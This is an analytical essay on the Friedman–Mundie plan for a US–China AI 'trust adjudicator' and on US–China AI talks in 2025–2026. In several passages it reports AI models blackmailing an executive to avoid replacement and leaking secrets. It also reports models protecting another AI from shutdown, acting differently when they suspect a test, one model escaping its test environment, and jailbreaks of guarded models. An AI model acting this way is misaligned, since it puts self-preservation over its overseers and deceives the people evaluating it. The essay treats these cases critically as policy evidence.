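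Friedman also concluded that models pursue "hidden goals," but in the rescue test Anthropic had written the goal into the instructions. The blackmail test supports him better because Anthropic gave some models no goal and told them only that a better version with the same priorities would replace them. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 86 percent of runs, while GPT-4.1 and three other models never or almost never did. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

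The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answered Friedman on September 15, 2025, in "Magical Thinking on AI," a post in her newsletter, *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, she argued that he had attributed mysterious powers to AI when its abilities come from human data and fairly simple mechanisms. She said researchers had already debunked his examples of machines that taught themselves languages or followed secret agendas. She wanted people, not machines, to lead regulation.

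Mitchell has the stronger argument about languages, and Friedman partly concedes the point. Mundie had told him that developers were astonished to find their AI translating when no one had programmed it to. But Mundie also explained that the system had absorbed several languages from its training data, as a child does in a bilingual home. Its ability to translate is therefore impressive but not mysterious.

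Calling the agendas "debunked" goes too far. A model may cancel a rescue only because its training data included many stories about robots that do such things, but if it were running a real building, the man would still die. Later tests have found more of this behavior. Fortune (2026) reports that when researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven newer models a task that would shut down another AI, all seven tried to protect that AI.

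The flyingpenguin blog post *Existential AI Threat Friedman Warns About is Craig Mundie*, a 2026 reply to a later column, complains more bluntly that Friedman "openly outsources his entire understanding of technology to a single person." It lists failed products that Mundie championed at Microsoft, including WebTV and the Pocket PC. Those failures are weak evidence about whether an AI referee would work, but relying on one source is a real weakness. In September 2025 Friedman quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on the danger, but he quoted only Mundie, the referee's inventor, on whether it was feasible.

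### How the adjudicator would work

The first of Mundie's three principles is that only AI can regulate AI, because human officials are too slow. Friedman compared these officials to a dog regulating the New York Stock Exchange.

The second is the trust adjudicator, an independent layer in every AI system that the two countries and their partners build. It would evaluate each action, whether a person or the machine started it, and block any that didn't meet a common threshold for safety and ethics.

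The third is a negotiating process like the one Washington and Moscow used for nuclear weapons. One US–China working group would design the technology, another would draft the laws, and the last would bring in other countries. Anyone who wanted to trade or connect with this "zone of trusted AI" would have to comply.

Mundie had been presenting parts of this proposal all year. In January he told an Oxford audience that AI should do the adjudicating, according to Lang's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. By early February, in Marketplace's *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements* (2025), he was calling for a treaty-like agreement among governments and industry leaders. In Lynn Thoman's podcast episode *AI Will Transform the World*, he said a voluntary approach would fail because society cannot get the outcome it wants if every developer of every application sets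 its own rules. He may have been less attached to the diplomatic timetable than Friedman's column implies. Faggella subtitled a podcast interview with him, *Co-Evolution with AI*, "Industry First, Regulators Later."

The adjudicator would begin with written law. Every major economy forbids theft, fraud and murder, and neither country would have to adopt the other's statutes. Where no written law applied, it would turn to doxa, Mundie's term for moral beliefs that people share without having written them down, such as honesty, fairness and respect for life. (In June, a summary of Mundie (2025), in *An Interview with Craig Mundie*, listed natural law as well, which Friedman's version leaves out.)

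At Oxford, the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield asked how a machine could follow human values without the senses and instincts through which people grasp them. Mundie answered with doxa, which Lang describes as deep assumptions that societies rely on and cannot fully put into words. Mundie presumably turned to fables because such assumptions are hard to write into a rulebook. Around March 2025, he worked with colleagues to teach a language model basic moral reasoning from 200 fables from two countries. Friedman calls it a small experiment and passes on Mundie's view that it "showed promise." He does not name the model or the countries, or say how they tested the model or whether it did better than the same model without the fables. Language models have usually been trained on many fables already, so without that comparison the test is no evidence that the adjudicator would work.

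Friedman does not explain how the adjudicator would handle his example of an artificial hip, but the steps are easy to work out. Suppose an American with the Chinese hip starts down a flight of stairs, and the hip's software proposes to stiffen the joint. The adjudicator checks for an applicable American law and finds none, so it applies doxa. It permits the change because the change protects the patient.

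Next the software proposes to send a record of his movements to the manufacturer in China. If American law requires his consent for this and he has not given it, the adjudicator blocks the transfer without considering doxa.

Now suppose the software calculates that the joint will last longer if he walks less, and proposes making long walks slightly uncomfortable without telling him. Perhaps no statute covers that, but doxa includes honesty, so the adjudicator should block it.

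People would most want the adjudicator to catch that last case, which is also the hardest to catch. The signal to the joint may look just like the harmless one on the stairs and differ only in the reason for it. If the adjudicator gets that reason from the hip's own software, it is relying on the system it is supposed to check. It also has to decide within a fraction of a second, before the patient takes his next step.

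### Conflicting laws and untrustworthy referees

When laws conflict, Friedman's rule is that an AI should obey those of the country where it is used, wherever its makers are. This works for the hip example but less well for an American chatbot in China, where the adjudicator would have to enforce Chinese censorship. American companies might accept that in exchange for access to the market, but it would be strange to call the result a shared ethics.

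Government hacking is a worse problem. Werbach points out that many of the most dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack or persuading people to spy, also have military or intelligence value, and that neither country is likely to give them up. Both governments would therefore want an adjudicator that stops criminals from hacking but allows their own agencies to do it. Once China's adjudicators had such an exception, Americans would have good reason to distrust a Chinese hip again, because they had feared Beijing's spies in the first place.

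Someone also has to make sure that the adjudicator is sound. Mundie told Thoman that people could fine-tune AI systems to focus on protecting civilization, and Anthropic's tests offer some support for this idea. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals and measured how often it leaked its company's secrets. It did so in 84 percent of runs when its goal was individual autonomy, but in only 2 percent when its goal was to put ethical principles first. An adjudicator whose only job is ethics might therefore behave better than the systems it supervises.

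In the same study, several models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway, so teaching a machine right from wrong, with fables or otherwise, does not ensure that it will act accordingly. A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 percent to 37 percent. When Anthropic asked the model to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 6.5 percent of the runs in which it said it was, and in 55.1 percent of those in which it said the situation was real. An inspector testing an adjudicator that behaved this way would greatly overestimate how well it behaves in real use.

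The plan is weakest for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can try to remove the adjudicator. At Oxford, Mundie accepted that open-source AI had a place but said it would need to be policed through technical controls. Werbach asks whether developers could add kill switches, or digital fingerprints that would show which model an attacker had used. A determined user could try to remove any existing version of either.

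Friedman would shut noncompliant systems out of the trusted zone. That is a serious threat to a company with products to sell, but not to a terrorist, who has nothing to sell. The adjudicator therefore suits Friedman's argument about trade much better than his argument about criminals, although the argument about criminals is more urgent.

### Why software is harder to verify than missiles

Friedman and Mundie call their plan an arms control regime, yet Friedman repeats his point from 2023 that private companies, not governments, control AI. He imagines a world in which everybody has a "nuclear bazooka" that can fire itself. He takes the working groups from arms control, along with the idea that rivals can limit a shared danger. He does not explain how either country would check that the other's adjudicators were genuine.

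Without such checks, an agreement may never get started. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks as evidence that a great enough threat can quickly bring even rivals together, but adds that states might still cooperate only if they can verify each other's compliance. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China each run its own verification. It would also bar each side from interfering with the other's satellites and other remote means of observation, a rule borrowed from the ABM treaty, which limited missile defenses.

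An adjudicator would be harder to verify than a missile, which changes little from month to month and sits in a silo that satellites can photograph. A company can show inspectors one version of the software and ship another, or replace the approved version overnight with an update. The artificial hip in Friedman's example would keep learning after it left the factory, so even an honest manufacturer could not promise that it still behaved as it had when the inspectors saw it. To examine the software properly, each country would have to open its companies' most valuable secrets to its chief rival.

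Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful. They concede that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but argue that physical access, such as inspections of data centers, can often take their place. This works because the largest data centers are few, enormous and hard to hide, whereas nobody can inspect every watch, toaster and hip implant. The research therefore gives more support to an agreement on how companies train and run the most powerful models than to a referee in every device. The two countries could bring the proposal closer to what inspectors can check by putting the adjudicator in the data centers that many devices rely on, but a hip implant has to keep working when it loses its connection.

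### An answer from Tsinghua

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, had replied to Friedman's March column within a month. In *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?*, Xiao (2025) agreed that cooperation was urgent and that the two countries had to rebuild basic trust. But Friedman expected a common safeguard to produce trust, while Xiao thought the governments needed some trust before they could cooperate on anything so serious. Xiao held that American export controls had damaged trust and that Trump had made it hard to know what to expect. Nearly a year after the Geneva talks, the two governments had not scheduled a second round.

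Xiao wanted each side to name the areas in which national security ruled out cooperation, and then stop adding to the list. Outside those areas, the two countries could compare safety policies and best practices, help developing countries, and work through the United Nations, where they had backed each other's resolutions on AI in 2024. Xiao also dwelt on AI's unreliability, including its false statements and the difficulty of seeing how it reaches an answer. An adjudicator that is itself an AI would have the same faults, though Xiao did not have one in mind.

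This program is much easier to begin than Friedman's, but much slower. If AGI was a year or two away, as Friedman believed, exchanges on best practices would not have produced a common safeguard in time. The exchanges might still have let the two countries' engineers compare how they test their models, which they would have to do before trusting a shared referee. Werbach also considered common testing methods a realistic place to start, because most of the work would be technical.

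## 2026: AI cyberattacks and the Trump–Xi talks

In September 2025, Friedman illustrated the danger of AI with a contrived experiment about a man trapped in a server room. By May 2026 he had better evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI had each built models so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the companies limited access to them. Singer (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had uncovered weaknesses that experts had missed for decades. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale.

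### What Mythos changed

Mythos changed the Trump administration's mind about talking to Beijing. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes a man who had urged the incoming Trump team during the presidential transition to continue Biden's AI dialogue with China and found it not particularly interested. "That's all changed in the past few weeks," he said in May. Officials told the same reporters that Mythos had alarmed both governments, prompting quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's trip to Beijing.

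Earlier warnings had mostly concerned AGI or machines with aims of their own, which a skeptical official could dismiss as speculation. A model that finds real security holes in software that banks use is harder to dismiss. Singer also expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon, and the US government would not be able to decide who could use them.

Bessent drew a more hawkish lesson. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

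Mythos supports both the hawks' argument about Beijing and Friedman's argument about criminals. The first country to get the best hacking model can repair its own software and break into its rival's before the rival can do the same. But once similar models spread, criminals will have them too, which makes Friedman's argument more urgent.

### Friedman's common foe

Friedman made his case for cooperation in *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026), a New York Times column published about a week before Trump met Xi in Beijing. The foe was agentic AI in the hands of terrorists, criminals or small states. Agentic AI carries out long tasks by itself using software tools. Friedman wrote that "two guys in a cave" with a laptop, the latest models and a satellite link could attack any society's critical infrastructure.

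The United States and China had spent years planting malware in each other's systems and stealing each other's information. Mundie argued that neither had shut down the other's power grid because each knew the other could retaliate in kind. He compared this to the mutually assured destruction that restrains nuclear powers. The two men in the cave have no power grid to lose, so the threat of retaliation in kind won't restrain them.

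Friedman cited no case of such an attack, and finding a flaw in a program is only one step toward shutting down a power grid. He and Mundie probably understated the skill the other steps would take. Still, the trend they described was real, and neither government could reverse it by winning the AI race.

Friedman compared the coming summit to Richard Nixon's 1972 meeting with Mao Zedong, which brought the two countries together against the Soviet Union. He had made the same comparison in December 2024, but the common enemy then was disorder in general. AI-driven hacking is a much more specific enemy. It is also an odd one, because American and Chinese companies are building the hacking models themselves and both governments would like to use them.

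Friedman wanted the US and Chinese governments to work with seven companies he called the "I7": Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta from the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance from China. Mundie thought the two countries should lead in controlling who gets agentic models and in building defenses for themselves and everyone else. Friedman also praised Trump for reportedly considering government oversight of models before release.

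Mundie now asked the two countries to cooperate "if only on this narrow issue," a much smaller request than the trust adjudicator of eight months earlier. Friedman did not mention the adjudicator.

The narrower plan is easier to carry out, particularly on defense. If a model finds a flaw in a program that hospitals in both countries use, the program's maker can repair it and make patients in both countries safer, without either government having to trust the other or agree with it about ethics. But intelligence agencies would rather use some flaws than see them repaired, which was also a problem for the adjudicator. Controlling who gets the models is even harder. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish open-weight models, so Beijing would have to make them withhold their most capable ones. Mallaby proposed offering China American chips in exchange for something similar. Friedman offered only protection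 from a shared danger, and he didn't say how Washington would know that a Chinese company was complying.

Friedman returned to the subject as Xi arrived in Washington in September. Argentina's La Nación ran the column under the headline *Controlar la IA es ahora más importante que la rivalidad* (2026), or "Controlling AI is now more important than the rivalry." In 2025 he had given competition and cooperation roughly equal weight. He opened the 2026 column with Trump's prediction in early 2020 that the coronavirus would miraculously disappear by April, and urged the two presidents to act before a crisis forced them to, when it would be too late.

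In May Friedman wrote that there was "no more road" down which to kick the can, but by November he seemed to expect a longer wait. In *El gran cambio que se viene en las relaciones USA-China* (2026), which Uruguay's El País published as Trump and Xi gathered in Shenzhen, he predicted that in 2027 both countries would fully grasp the scale of AI, as an astonishing opportunity and an unprecedented threat.

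There is no good evidence that Friedman brought about the talks. Officials attributed them to alarm over Mythos, and Friedman noted in May that people already expected agentic AI to be on the summit's agenda.

### A hawk's case for a treaty

Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk, came to favor a treaty for different reasons. On his podcast in July, he said a treaty "is going to have to be on the table." NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* reconstructs his reasoning.

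Harris began with Fable, a version of Mythos with guardrails that Anthropic had added to make it refuse dangerous requests. Users often get around guardrails with jailbreaks, which Harris said no one knew how to stop. He considered it "100 percent guaranteed" that America's adversaries, including China, would jailbreak Mythos and comparable OpenAI models after their release. The Trump administration had kept Fable and a new OpenAI model off the market for some weeks while it assessed the risks. Harris criticized how Trump had used this power but thought the caution was reasonable.

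If every powerful model has to wait for government tests, American companies lose money and American AI advances more slowly, while China can keep going. Harris saw two ways to prevent China from exploiting the delay. The United States could sign an enforceable, verifiable treaty with China, or it could "degrade, deter, disrupt" China's ability to build AI. He called the second option "sub-threshold warfare," meaning hostile acts such as sabotage that stop short of open war.

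Harris's argument is important because it doesn't depend on trusting China or wishing it well. He believes Beijing will exploit any American weakness, and concludes that it is too risky for America to be careful alone. Other hawks would rely on America's lead to cover the delay that caution causes, but Harris's alternatives look more realistic as that lead shrinks.

A treaty would also only delay the release of models. If no one learns to stop jailbreaks, a model held back for six months will be as easy to jailbreak as one held back for six days. The delay would still be useful if companies spent it repairing the flaws that the model had found, because an attacker who later jailbroke it would have fewer flaws to exploit.

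Harris called verification "very hard," but sabotage is also risky, because China could sabotage American data centers in return and neither side could be sure the exchange would stop short of war.

NonZero, which is not hawkish, welcomed the conversion but argued that the two countries would need deep economic, cultural and scientific ties as well as a treaty, partly because people who work together learn things about each other's countries that inspectors would miss. Singer thought a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable, and wanted talks confined to extreme risks. Governments still arguing over tariffs and chips are much more likely to manage the limited talks Singer wanted.

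### The talks before 2026

Biden's officials had tried something similar in Geneva in May 2024, but the two sides sent mismatched delegations. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the delegations differed because Beijing saw the dialogue partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, while Washington saw it as a specialized channel for managing risk.

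In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed on a statement about nuclear weapons but set up nothing to carry it out. In 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still called it the two countries' only concrete understanding about AI. The Geneva channel operated once, then lapsed when Trump took office.

### Beijing, May 2026

According to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May and agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on it. Before the summit, a senior American official had said that the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI. The channel remained only an American aim, and neither it nor the dialogue was operating yet.

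Singer had suggested that the two sides begin with testing. Companies use "red teams," whose members try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the weakness before release. American and Chinese experts could compare how they organize these teams without revealing the prompts that draw out sensitive information, or any specialized biological knowledge that would make a model more dangerous. He had some reason to think Chinese experts would take part seriously, because Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's.

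The governments took four months to start talks. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* relayed a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American side. The consultant Paul Triolo expected the first meeting to produce agreement on basic definitions at most, such as what counts as a frontier model.

### Washington, September 2026

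On September 20 Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept chip controls out of the proposal and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirms that the two teams discussed AI during that round of trade consultations. This appears to have been the first working exchange on AI between the two governments since Geneva.

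At the end of Xi's state visit, both governments announced that they had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical except in their name for the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and said Xi had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government kept calling it AI, so the two sides fell slightly short of the agreement on basic terms that Triolo had hoped for.

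The channel is a sensible idea. In remarks published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, researchers at the center warn that a government could easily mistake an AI cyber incident for deliberate escalation. If an American company's model escaped from a test and started probing a Chinese bank's computers, officials in Beijing would see an attack coming from the United States. They would have much less reason to retaliate if Washington quickly told them that it was an accident and which connections to block.

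Something like the first half of this had just happened. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, points out that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in the week of the summit, after one broke out of its testing environment and took unauthorized actions on the internet. Other OpenAI agents had interacted unexpectedly with US government agencies' websites.

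For the channel to help, the company has to notice the escape and tell its government, an official has to judge it serious enough to report, and the other side has to believe the report. Prescott wrote that the channel might amount to no more than Bessent and a Chinese vice premier picking up their phones. He also cited a report that China had not explicitly signed on. Beijing's statement largely settles whether China agreed, but not whether the channel is more than a phone call. As late as November 17, the governments had not publicly said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

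Even a well-run channel would be much less than Friedman wanted. It could stop an accident from becoming a crisis between governments, but it wouldn't keep a hacking model away from criminals. Trump showed little interest in going further. Two days before the state dinner, he told the United Nations that America would encourage AI, "not rein it in," and listed worries about its safety among what he considers hoaxes. After meeting Xi, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, though Xi has said otherwise in public.

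### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent sounded more ambitious in a November 10 speech, reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This was an expectation rather than an agreement, but it was close to what Singer had recommended in May and what Werbach had thought a realistic place to begin.

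Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, they went well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent spoke at one point of any military decision and at others only of "major" military actions or operations. A defensive system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a person can react might violate the broader version but not the narrower one.

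The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) quotes no military agreement. It reports that Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control," a wish about AI in general. The Lima statement had an agreed text, but the evidence for the Shenzhen agreement is mainly one participant's television interview. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

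The governments had also promised another round of the AI dialogue in November, but neither Bessent's nor Xinhua's account of Shenzhen mentions one. The September exchange therefore remains the strongest evidence that the new arrangements have operated at all.

Bessent's position is now fairly close to Friedman's co-opetition, though Bessent gives priority to America's technological lead. He said that keeping humans in charge of military operations had "nothing to do with competition." In the same interview, he called American laboratories' lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again.

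A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that such safety talks are meant to contain China. The leader of the American side has said that nothing else would matter if China won, and his government is restricting China's access to chips while it asks for cooperation. McGuire has said that Chinese officials already believe Washington used arms control to defeat the Soviet Union. An incident channel would raise relatively little suspicion because it wouldn't slow either country's AI. Limits on training or releasing models would raise much more, since the country that is behind would give up its chance to catch up.

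The Americans are unlikely to offer China better chips. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 would remain the best chip China could buy, and that Trump had taken "a very firm line." Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their tariff truce is also unresolved.
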